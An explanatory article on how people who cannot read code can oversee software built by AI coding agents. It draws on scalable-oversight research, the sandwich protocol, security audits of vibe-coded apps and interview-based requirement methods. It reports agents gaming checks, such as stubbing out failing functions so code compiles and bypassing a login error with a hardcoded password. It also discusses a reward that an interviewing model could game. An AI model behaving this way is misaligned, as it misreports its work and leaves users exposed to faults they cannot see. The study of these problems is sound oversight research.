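# Whether people can oversee AI-built software they cannot evaluate themselves

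## Building software without being able to judge the code

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes computer code in a loop until it judges the task done. The user describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and the agent produces it. This takes no knowledge of programming, so people who have never read a line of code now own working software. Professional programmers use the same agents and get back more code than they have time to read. Both groups are responsible for programs they have not checked by reading the code, as programmers traditionally do. AI safety researchers were already studying the general problem of how a person can supervise a system that is better at the task than the person is, and the experimental design they settled on fits software fairly well.

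### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, the model can only produce text, so the agent includes ordinary software that gives the model tools to open and edit files, run commands and see the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses to handle a request. The agent first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folder it is working in, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply requests a tool call, the agent runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model.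 This can happen hundreds of times for a single request. The loop ends when the model replies with only a message, such as "I added the file you asked for", and the user can then respond.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for a coding agent built on its Claude models, gives an example in which the user types "fix the failing tests". (Tests are short programs that run another program and compare the result with the expected one.) The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The user need not see any of these steps.

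Oversight depends a good deal on who decides that the work is finished, and by default the model does. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a model given an ordinary request stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, and the user then checks the result by hand. Users can also set an explicit goal, such as a minimum speed score for a web page, and a second model then checks whether the goal has been met each time the first tries to stop. This works best when the goal is a number, but a person who cannot program will often not know which number to ask for.

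Two other features of these agents reduce what the user sees. Claude Code can ask permission before every file edit and command, but recent versions default to an automatic filter that reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once, the agent compresses it into a summary, which can omit detailed instructions the user gave early on, so the model no longer has them.

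### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described talking to the agent out loud, accepting every change without reading it, pasting in error messages without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug would not go away. The aim was to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy is an expert programmer who could have read the code but chose not to. He thought the approach was tolerable for throwaway weekend projects.

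*Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, draws on the post to define vibe coding as building an application by telling a language model what to build, trying the result and prompting for changes, without looking at the code. The entry distinguishes this from "agentic programming", where a model may also write every line but a programmer reviews the code and cares about its structure. Karpathy has since made a similar distinction. In a talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he says vibe coding raises the floor for everyone, while "agentic engineering" preserves the quality bar of professional software.

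Many people use "vibe coding" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Engadget's *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?* applies it to any development in which a language model generates some or all of the code. The narrower sense is more useful because it covers only users who have to judge a program by its behaviour alone. It probably fits Engadget's example, in which the reporter's neighbour, a former veterinary technician, vibe coded an app to track her elderly cat's insulin shots.

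### Lacking the skill, or having too much to read

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, observe that coding agents let people without training build systems they otherwise couldn't, and also produce more code than even experts can meaningfully inspect. The cat's owner is one of those untrained people. Without a programming course, she could spend a month reading the app's code and be no closer to knowing whether the app was sound.

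In a survey of professional developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 respondents agreed that they could not read code line by line as fast as agents generate it. About half also found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, which suggests that more reading time would only partly help. These are developers' impressions of their own work, so they show that the difficulty is common but are weak evidence of how many faults get through.

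The port of Bun shows how much code AI can produce. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer, running about 64 instances of Claude at once at the peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. This is an insider's account, since Sumner works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025 and whose unreleased model did the translating.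 *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from the outside newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that the first full draft took about two days. None of that draft worked yet, and most of the remaining time went on fixing compiler errors and failing tests.

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take more than eleven and a half days, slightly longer than the port took.

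Sumner says he read "a lot" of the new code side by side with the old, but he did not read all of it. For the rest, he relied on other instances of Claude, used only to find faults, and on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and work the same whatever language Bun is written in. The port broke 19 things that he knows of, all since fixed. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in the two languages but means something different. In one case, a line of Zig performed an action and checked the result, but the matching line of Rust did so only in the version that developers use for debugging. The public version omitted the whole line, so a feature that refreshes a web page while its author edits it stopped working for some projects. A tired expert comparing the two files could easily have approved that line.

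Another episode from the port shows how Sumner's position differed from the cat owner's. He asked for all of Bun's components to compile, and Claude achieved this partly by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. Sumner noticed, and changed the instructions so that the reviewing instances would reject such workarounds. He could notice because he had written the first version of Bun and could judge any line he opened. An expert with too much code to read can check a sample, focusing on the parts where a fault would do the most harm. Sampling doesn't help someone who cannot judge the sample, so a method that worked for Sumner may not work for a non-expert, meaning a user who could neither write the software nor judge its code unaided.

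Real users are often short of both skill and time. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, call the user's weakness "situational" for this reason. They trace it to a specification gap between what users want and what they manage to ask for, and a verification gap between what the software does and what users can check.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwich protocol

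Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not do or check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) mainly concerns future systems that outperform people at most things. Oversight of such systems is hard to study because, if nobody can check the work, nobody can tell whether a method of supervising it succeeded.

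Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an approach she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, and ask whether the less capable group can get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could. In her first example, expert software engineers use demonstrations and feedback to train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code then try to match that performance by some process of their own. Cotra guessed that useful kinds of help would include models that explain technical terms, splitting the problem among many people, and getting the model to explain its actions in terms the overseers understand.

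Bowman and colleagues' sandwich protocol has three roles. The non-expert understands what the task is for but lacks some skill or knowledge needed to do it reliably, or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most or all of the needed ability but may not use it the way the non-expert wants. The expert can judge the result. The expert takes no part while the non-expert works with the model, and the non-expert may not even consult written material by experts. At the end, the expert grades what the two produced.

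The design depends on an expert grader who took no part in the session. The non-expert stops when convinced that the model is doing the job well, but people can be just as convinced after a session that failed, and it takes someone with the missing skill to tell the difference. If a method of supervision made people confident in bad software, a study that asked participants only whether they were satisfied would rate the method a success, and the more misleading the method, the higher its rating would be. Vibe coders ordinarily work with no expert available, and the long-run hope is for methods reliable enough that a non-expert in that position gets things right on the first attempt.

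The design is difficult to apply to software, partly because the grader faces the same mass of code as everyone else. Zhou and colleagues, who adapted the protocol to vibe coding, mostly scored a requirements document (a written account of what the software should do) because reviewing large codebases takes so much expertise. Bowman and colleagues did not need an expert grader in their 2022 experiment because they used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Graders also need to know what the software's owner had in mind. An engineer can establish that an app leaks personal data, but cannot judge whether it is the app the owner wanted without that information. Zhou and colleagues wrote down the user's intent before each trial, which real users rarely do.

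### Good software, knowing that it is good, and learning

The expert's grade shows whether the software is good, but not whether the user can tell or has learned anything while building it. Any of these can happen without the others.

Even if the agent built the insulin app properly, so that the records survive a lost phone and no stranger can read them, the owner sees a list of shots with the right times next to them. She would see the same list if the backups were empty, so she cannot tell that the software is good, and she knows no more about programming than she did before.

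Suppose a café owner's AI agent has built a booking page. An engineer friend gives her a check to run, and it shows that any visitor can download the customer list. She can now tell that the page is bad, but she could not have written the check and does not know how to repair the page.

A student spends a month asking an agent to explain every change it makes, and by the end can write small programs without help. But the student's own website still stores passwords as plain text, a flaw that none of the explanations covered, and the student wrongly believes the site is secure.

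Because these outcomes can diverge, researchers need to measure each one separately. An expert can grade the software. To test whether users can tell sound programs from faulty ones, researchers have to compare users' verdicts with the expert's on both kinds. If 90 out of 100 programs are sound, a user who approves all of them is right 90 times but has caught none of the faulty ones. Learning is harder to measure, because understanding what one's own program contains and how it behaves (code comprehension) differs from being able to do a new task without the AI (transferable skill).

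A user with no expert to consult can still try repeated dialogue, cross-checking or asking the AI for a justification. In repeated dialogue, the user keeps asking questions, answering the agent's questions and requesting changes until the result seems right. In cross-checking, other AI agents, called reviewing agents, look for faults in what the first agent built. A justification is the AI's reasons or evidence for a choice it made or a claim about its work, such as the claim that the backups can be restored.

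## What a person who cannot read code can still check

The manager of a small clinic has a coding agent build a website where patients book appointments. She knows how the clinic runs but cannot read code. The site seems to work, because when a patient picks a time, the booking appears in the receptionist's calendar. But the site must also prevent patients from opening each other's records by changing a number in the page's address, store passwords in a form that is useless to a thief, and let the clinic restore its bookings from a backup if the server fails. Using the site does not show her whether it meets these requirements.

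### Gaps in asking and gaps in checking

The manager's first request left the specification gap that Zhou and colleagues describe between what users want and what they manage to ask for. She asked for online booking, text reminders and a page where patients see their appointments, but she didn't ask the agent to keep patients' records separate because she has never had to tell a receptionist to do so.

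A better request narrows this gap but may not narrow the verification gap, which is the gap between what the software does and what the user can check. If she adds "store passwords securely" to her request, the login page looks the same whether or not the agent stores them securely.

A visible property is one she can judge by using the site, such as whether a booking appears. Ordinary use does not reveal hidden properties, but deliberate tests reveal some of them, and a few of those tests need no programming.

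Access to records is the easiest of the three to test. Suppose the address of a patient's record ends in "1041". If the site checks only that visitors have logged in, and not whether the record is theirs, any patient can type 1042 and read someone else's. Security specialists call this broken access control, which *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) defines as a mismatch between the access the code allows and the access its owners intended. The manager can create accounts for two invented patients, log in as one and paste in the address of the other's record. If the record opens, the site is faulty. A refusal tells her about that page only, because the page that cancels appointments may lack the same check, and this test misses the many requests browsers send that never show in the address bar.

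Automated scanners are poor at finding this fault. *ABSENTIA* (2026) reports a trial on 30 publicly disclosed cases in which two standard scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none. The paper's own tool, which infers from each application the rules it should enforce, found 19, but only about half of its reports were correct. A missing check leaves nothing suspicious in the code, so a scanner would need the rules on who may see what. The manager knows that patients may see their own records, receptionists may see everyone's, and perhaps parents may see their children's. If someone told her to run the test, she could serve as the test oracle (whatever decides whether a program's output is right) for this property.

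Password storage is harder to check. A well-built site stores only a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can practically turn back into the password. Checking this requires looking in the database, which the manager might be able to do herself because some hosting services display it in the browser. A column of readable passwords would prove the fault, but unreadable text would not prove that the passwords were hashed. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an application with an "encrypt" function that merely rewrote secret login tokens in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and she could not tell the result from properly protected data.

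To test the backup, someone has to load it into an empty copy of the site and see whether the old bookings are there. The manager can easily judge the result, but she probably can't do the restore safely, since a mistake could overwrite the live site. She would have to ask the agent to do it, then check that she wasn't looking at the live site instead. She could do this by making a new booking on the live site after the backup is taken. If that booking appears in the copy, the copy is showing live data.

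Hidden properties also include how hard the site will be to change. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) reports that duplicated lines averaged about 60% in three projects built with Replit, compared with 7% or less for v0 and none for Lovable. Three projects are too few to rank the tools. Duplicated code can run correctly, but when the clinic changes its cancellation rule, the agent may update one copy and miss another.

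### How often the hidden parts are faulty

Two programs can offer the same features but differ greatly in security. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build six web applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. It built each one twice, once from a request that described only the features and once from a request that added general security requirements, such as checking each user's permissions and storing passwords only as hashes. A basic check confirmed that both versions of each application had the requested features. Scanners and manual tests found 51 confirmed weaknesses in the features-only versions and 24 in the others. All 13 weaknesses that Andročec rated critical or high were in the features-only versions. Three of those versions stored passwords as plain text.

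The added section was the same for all six applications, so the clinic manager could paste it into her own request without understanding it. That would take little effort and be worth doing, but the evidence that it works is weak. Andročec generated each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance, and a single analyst made all the judgements. In SusVibes, a 2025 benchmark that Andročec cites, a leading agent produced working solutions in 61% of 200 tasks but secure ones in only 10.5%, and adding hints about vulnerabilities to the request barely helped.

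She could not have relied on a scanner either. The most serious weakness in the twelve programs was a secret key written directly into the code, which let an attacker forge a login as any user. Andročec confirmed this weakness by hand. No scanner had reported it as exploitable, and the most severe scanner alert was false.

Deng and colleagues audited applications that were already online. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. They kept 9,041 applications in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the later changes and the lines of code. Of these, 984 were web applications running in public, and the researchers picked 200 at random. AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports on them. After merging duplicates and discarding faults that an attacker could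 not exploit, two researchers reviewed each remaining case and kept it only if both agreed.

That left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one, and 64% had broken access control. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information, much like the failure the clinic manager should fear.

This is close to an audit of software made by non-programmers, but Deng and colleagues selected applications by how much of the code AI wrote, regardless of who gave the instructions. The sample therefore probably mixes applications made by non-experts with applications made by programmers who chose not to read the code. It covers only projects whose code is public, and it has no comparison group of similar sites written by people. The researchers print industry figures beside their own but warn against comparing them directly. The audit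 is good evidence that serious hidden faults are normal in vibe-coded websites, but it provides little evidence about whether human programmers would have done better.

Deng and colleagues attribute 63% of the faults to gaps in knowledge, where the user or the agent failed to recognise what security required. Another 8% arose because the agent cleared a visible error by weakening a protection, which is more troubling for anyone who checks only what is visible. In one application, the agent got round a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. If the clinic manager reported that her receptionist couldn't log in, a repair of this kind would look like a success, and she would have no reason to suspect that her report had led to a new security hole.

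Other measurements look milder, partly because they count different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. The median application in Deng and colleagues' collection has 100 files, so a low rate per file could still mean a fault in nearly every application. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looks at changes that AI agents proposed to existing projects and reports that 98.53% of them left the number of vulnerabilities the same. An agent has fewer chances to make a mistake when it changes a project that already has its protections in place than when it builds a whole site.

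A count from Georgia Tech seems even more reassuring. *Bad Vibes*, a university news page from April 2026, reports 74 vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code, 14 of them critical and 25 high-severity, among more than 43,000 security advisories (public notices of software flaws). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the researchers find the change that fixed each flaw, trace back to the change that introduced it, and check that change for an AI tool's signature, such as a tag naming the tool as co-author. AI agents then examine the project's history to judge whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

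The 74 are less than 0.2% of the 43,849 advisories, but this is not the share of flaws that AI causes. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told The Register that 74 is a lower bound (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*), because some tools leave no signature and some authors remove it. OpenClaw, a heavily vibe-coded project, has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Extrapolating roughly from projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher. The project's own page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, shows another limit. Tracing starts from a fix, and in a slightly later count only 24% of the advisories came with one.

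The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 35 in March, but people were also using coding agents more, so the increase does not show that the code got worse. The clinic's site would probably never be counted, because advisories mostly concern software that many people install.

### Judging the builder instead of the code

People who cannot judge a doctor's or mechanic's work often judge the doctor or mechanic instead. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether laypeople can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival without becoming experts themselves. Laypeople can check "exoteric" statements but not "esoteric" ones, and much of what experts say is esoteric. Goldman thought justified trust was still sometimes possible, and he discussed five sources of evidence laypeople could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third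 parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson can rarely judge an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman considered this a modest sign of greater expertise. He trusted quick, smooth replies much less, since a well-coached witness can give them too. A coding agent replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, so a manager who cannot read code can learn almost nothing from its manner. She also usually hears from only one agent, with no rival to raise the objections she cannot think of.

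**Agreement.** A second opinion adds evidence only so far as it is independent of the first, and Goldman showed why with probabilities. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound sites and 30% of faulty ones. Approval is then three times as likely if the site is sound, so a manager who started at even odds should now think it 3 to 1 that her site is sound. For a second reviewer, Y, who agrees with the first, X, she should multiply those odds by

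P(Y approves, given that X approves and the site is sound) ÷ P(Y approves, given that X approves and the site is faulty).

If Y has the same error rates as X but errs independently, this is again 90% divided by 30%, and the odds rise to 9 to 1. If Y approves whatever X approves, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. The odds also stay at 3 to 1 if Y echoes 80% of X's approvals, whether or not X was right. Y's agreement raises the odds only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen because Y examined the site separately, or because Y went through X's reasoning and tested it against objections X had not considered.

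Philosophers dispute how general this principle is. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The worry is still hard to dismiss when the second opinion comes from another copy of the same model, which is likely to miss the same flaws. Zhao points out that models repeat their mistakes, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one project can search for it in thousands of others. A model from another company may be more independent, but the manager can't tell how much more. Her test with two patient accounts is independent in a more useful way, because it doesn't rely on any model's reading of the code.

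**Appraisal by others.** Human experts have degrees, licences and colleagues who can vouch for them. The closest equivalent for a coding agent is a benchmark score, and its usefulness depends on what the benchmark measures. In the SusVibes results, the same agent scored 61% for code that worked and 10.5% for code that was also secure. A manager who chose her agent by a ranking based only on working code would learn little about hidden properties such as security.

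Outward signs of care have also become less reliable. Willison (2026), a software engineer with 25 years' experience, writes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he used to take thorough tests, good documentation and a long history of changes as signs that a project's author had been careful. He can now produce all of these with an agent in half an hour, and says he can't tell by looking whether the quality is there, even in his own projects. Goldman's idea applies much better if the manager pays a human security tester to examine the finished site. She still has to choose the tester, but she can go by credentials and past clients, as people normally do.

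**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Laypeople can often find out who paid an expert. A coding agent earns no fee, but its maker profits when people use it. Agents' tendency to put working features ahead of security matters more to the clinic. Deng and colleagues attribute 23% of the vulnerabilities they found to this tendency, including the login repair. If the manager knows about this bias, she knows where to be suspicious, but it doesn't help her choose between agents if they all share it.

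Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best source of evidence for a layperson, because claims that only experts can evaluate now may become ones that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. A layperson who has watched someone get many such predictions right has good reason to believe the next one.

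A coding agent can earn this kind of record on properties the user can see, since every booking that arrives is a small success. Willison says he has stopped reviewing every line his agents write, because they keep getting straightforward work right. This makes him uneasy because an agent has no professional reputation to lose, and each unchecked success makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. He now puts more weight on whether someone has used a program every day for a couple of weeks than on its tests and documentation.

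Daily use reveals much less about hidden properties, because their failures may never be noticed. A stranger could copy every patient's record without anything changing on the manager's screen. Two years of smooth bookings would be good evidence that bookings work but almost no evidence of privacy, and by then the company might have replaced the model behind the agent. Public counts can't be used to rank agents by safety either, because Claude Code appears most often in the Georgia Tech data partly because it reliably signs its work. The manager can gather some of the missing evidence herself by repeating the two-account test after every change to the site and having a backup restored every few months, though she would learn nothing about the passwords from either test.

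## Guiding the AI through repeated questions and answers

The clinic manager's easiest option is to keep talking to the agent. This might draw out requirements she hadn't thought to mention, and it might help her find out whether the finished site meets them. The evidence for the first benefit is much stronger than for the second.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

The 2022 sandwich experiment by Bowman and colleagues tested whether people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model just by questioning it. Ten people answered hard multiple-choice questions with a chat assistant that often got such questions wrong. Five worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, so they depended on the assistant to find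 the relevant passages. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

On the exam questions, people and the model each averaged 57% alone and 75% together. On the stories, people alone scored 49%, the model alone 59%, and the two together 77%. To improve the model's scores without human help, the researchers had it reason through each question 20 times and used the attempt that another model rated best. This raised its scores to 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the stories, about ten points below the pairs. Published estimates for human experts are 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the stories.

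People who lacked the knowledge still got better answers from the model than it gave when asked directly. Their notes and transcripts show some of their methods. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking the full question. They asked whether each answer option was true or false in a separate conversation, which exposed inconsistencies. They came to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

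Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underrating themselves to slightly overrating themselves. On the stories, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, so confidence ended up close to accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that the story readers could check a quotation against the page, while the exam takers mostly had to trust the assistant. This is tentative, because only four people did each task. The clinic manager is in both positions, since she can check what the agent tells her about bookings against her screen but has to trust what it says about passwords.

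The four participants' pooled answers had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to doubt it. The assistant also tended to defer to them, which was useful when their corrections were right, but it sometimes accepted their misunderstandings too.

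A vibe coder has a harder job than these participants had. The researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. They were also given fully written questions, each with four possible answers, one of them right, whereas the clinic manager has to work out what the questions are. The published results leave out one person from each group who did very well without help, which Bowman and colleagues admit makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help at all.

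### Breaking a request into small decisions

Zhou and colleagues designed Scalable Interactive Oversight, a method in which a model interviews the user and writes a requirements document that a coding agent can then build from. They published it in February 2026, and a version appeared at ICML, a large machine learning conference, as *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*.

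The interview starts with a brief request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The model turns the request into a requirement tree, an outline with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed, reliability and security), user experience, and business rules. Each branch divides into topics small enough to settle in a few questions. The model works through the topics in order, finishing one branch before it starts the next.

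The model asks closed questions on each topic. The user picks an option or ranks several, and adds a confidence between 0 and 1. If they don't understand a question, they can reply DontKnow, and the model should explain it in plainer terms. If a question concerns something they don't care about, they can reply DontCare, and the model should skip the matter or try another angle.

After each topic, the model summarises the user's preferences, adds the summary to the earlier ones, and reconsiders the rest of the outline. It can add, remove or change any topic it has not yet covered. In one published example, a user planning a Spanish-language news site chose professionals as its main readers and data journalism as its speciality. The model then deleted a topic on market analysis.

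Suppose the clinic manager had gone through such an interview before the agent built her site. One question under core functions is whether patients may cancel online at any time, online up to 24 hours before the appointment, or only by phone. She picks 24 hours, with a confidence of 0.9. Another question is how the clinic should fill the free slot, and she ranks "the receptionist decides" above "an automatic waiting list". The model records both preferences, deletes a later topic on waiting-list messages, and adds one on how the receptionist will see which slots are free.

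Later, under non-functional requirements, the model asks whether she prefers hourly incremental backups or a full copy every night. She replies DontKnow. The model then asks how many bookings her staff could put back by phoning patients if the server broke. The options are none, half a day's worth or a full day's worth, and she picks half a day's, with a confidence of 0.7. When it asks which data centre should hold the copies, she replies DontCare and it moves on. The requirements document now includes a requirement that the clinic must never lose more than half a day of bookings.

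The method works best in cases like this. The manager could not have specified a backup schedule, but she knows better than any engineer how much lost work her staff can tolerate. The coding agent would now have an instruction about backups, which her original request left out.

### How much the interview helped

To score an interview, Zhou and colleagues took 37 existing websites and had a model write a requirements document for each one, which stood for the user's full intent. A model then split each of these target documents into separate criteria, such as "responsive design". The alignment score of a document D that comes out of an interview is the share of the criteria it meets:

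score(D) = (1/m) × Σᵢ 1[D satisfies rᵢ]

Here r₁ to rₘ are the criteria, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Another model did the judging, and in practice it could also give half a mark for a requirement that the document described in too little detail.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of producing the document. In the first, a coding agent wrote it from the opening request alone. In the second, the model and the user had an ordinary free conversation. The third used the requirement tree. The table gives the overall scores they report, with the plain average of their reported scores for the five branches in brackets.

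| Model | No dialogue | Free dialogue | Requirement tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (0.483) | 0.503 (0.569) | 0.670 (0.670) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (0.598) | 0.565 (0.555) | 0.618 (0.618) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (0.464) | 0.359 (0.403) | 0.554 (0.528) |

The tree scored highest with all three models. On the reported scores, it beat free dialogue by 33% with GPT-5, 9% with Claude and 54% with Gemini. The abstract gives only the "54% improvement in alignment", which is the relative gain for Gemini, the model that did worst in free dialogue. Compared with no dialogue, the tree raised Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by less than 4%.

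With Claude and Gemini, free conversation scored lower than no conversation. Perhaps a model that writes alone includes everything a site of that kind usually has, while a conversation limits the document to the few things the user brought up. The comparison is imperfect because the documents produced without conversation came from full coding agents and the others did not. Still, the clinic manager would naturally use free conversation, and this experiment gives her little reason to expect much from it.

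The figures in brackets cast doubt on the size of the gains. Five of the nine overall scores match the plain average to within 0.003. The other four include all three free-dialogue scores, and those for GPT-5 and Gemini are well below their averages. On plain averages, the tree's gain over free dialogue falls to 18% for GPT-5 and 31% for Gemini, and rises slightly to 11% for Claude.

No fixed set of branch weights can explain this discrepancy in the GPT-5 figures. Zhou and colleagues define the overall score as the share of criteria met across all branches, so a branch with more criteria would count for more. But the tree's lead over free dialogue was at most 0.128 on any single branch, so no weighted average of the leads can exceed 0.128, yet the overall scores differ by 0.167. Weights that vary from site to site might account for the difference, or the table may contain an error. The abstract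 of the ICML version repeats the 54% without explaining it. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, because the tree beat free dialogue on every branch with GPT-5 and Claude, and on four out of five with Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time with GPT-5. Closed questions alone raised the score for core functions from 0.576 to 0.623. Carrying preferences forward and revising the outline raised it to 0.740, even when a weaker model did the revising. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from remembering what the user has said and acting on it, and less from making the questions easy to answer. The main results give the starting score as 0.676 instead of 0.576, another difference that the paper doesn't explain.

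### Who the users were

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the users in these comparisons. It received the whole target document and instructions to act as an entrepreneur who cannot code and has a high-school understanding of technology. On a test set of 272 exchanges, its answers matched those of human annotators about 68% of the time, fairly close to the roughly 72% rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers couldn't use Claude or GPT-5 for this role because neither would play a non-expert who replies DontCare or DontKnow.

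The simulated user still has a great advantage over the clinic manager because it has a complete list of requirements. She would discover some of hers only when a question raised them, and she might answer the fortieth question less carefully than the first.

One hired non-expert also worked through ten cases with GPT-5, again from requirements the researchers supplied. The scores rose as the interview went on, but the researchers report no free conversation with the same person for comparison. In one printed exchange about a tool for monitoring a website's speed, this person answered two of three questions by accepting whatever the model recommended. This is sensible for a non-expert, but it left those decisions to the model. The resulting document scored zero on two features the target required, a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect.

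Zhou and colleagues also had Claude Code build websites from some of the documents. A model scored the sites against the same criteria, giving 0.338 to those made without dialogue and 0.656 to those made with the tree. Human judges, who scored only the sites that could be put online, gave 0.453 and 0.520, an improvement about a fifth as large. If the sites they scored were similar to those the model scored, the model probably gave too much credit to documents and sites that resembled what it would produce as a thorough answer.

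Both kinds of judge checked whether the requested features were present, but neither audited the code. Zhou and colleagues write that they did not fully study supervision of code and do not intend the method for safety-critical uses. A website that holds patient records is at least close to being a safety-critical use.

### Penalising the DontCare reply

The researchers also trained a smaller model to conduct better interviews. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version of the reward used only the user's replies on each topic:

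reward = −(number of DontCare replies) ÷ (number of replies)

The appeal is that this needs no expert. A company could collect the signal from ordinary users while they work.

But the model could earn this reward by not asking about hidden properties. People reply DontCare both to questions that don't matter and to questions whose importance they can't see, and the formula penalizes both equally. A manager who has never lost any data may not care about backups, so a model could avoid DontCare by asking only about cancellation rules. It could also learn to rephrase questions about hidden properties, as in the question about phoning patients. Rephrasing would earn just as much reward and be far more useful to the clinic. DontKnow replies carry no penalty, so the formula doesn't discourage questions just because they are difficult.

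The published scores slightly support the worry. The researchers trained the model on the product overview and core functions, then tested it on all five branches. Training on users' replies alone raised the score for core functions from 0.554 to 0.590, but the score for non-functional requirements, which include security and backups, fell from 0.539 to 0.522. In a second test, GPT-5 revised the outline and wrote the document. Core functions rose from 0.641 to 0.682, and non-functional requirements from 0.642 to 0.643. When the researchers added rewards for matching the target document, non-functional requirements scored 0.554 in the first test and 0.657 in the second. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the researchers didn't design the experiment to answer this question.

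The simulated user makes the problem harder to detect. The researchers told it to reply DontCare to anything outside the target document, and they had left low-level technical details out of those documents to reflect what non-experts ask for. If a target document never mentions password storage, asking about it can't raise the AI's reward and may lower it, and a document that specifies it properly scores no higher. Including an expert's judgement in the reward would help only if the expert's criteria covered such details.

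An interviewing model can include safeguards without asking about them. In a case about a university website, the printed questions covered the site's goals, what would make it look trustworthy, and how to organise its pages. The resulting document still required encrypted password storage, role-based access rights, and backups at least daily. None of the eight criteria printed beside it concerned backups. A model that stops asking about backups might therefore still specify them, but the owner would not know about them unless she read the document closely, and she would have no reason to have a backup tested.

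### When an AI gives the instructions too

In these interviews, the user makes the decisions by answering the model's questions. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an AI takes over the user's role as well. It reports 20 experiments with 737 people. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a language that describes images in code, and anyone can judge the result.

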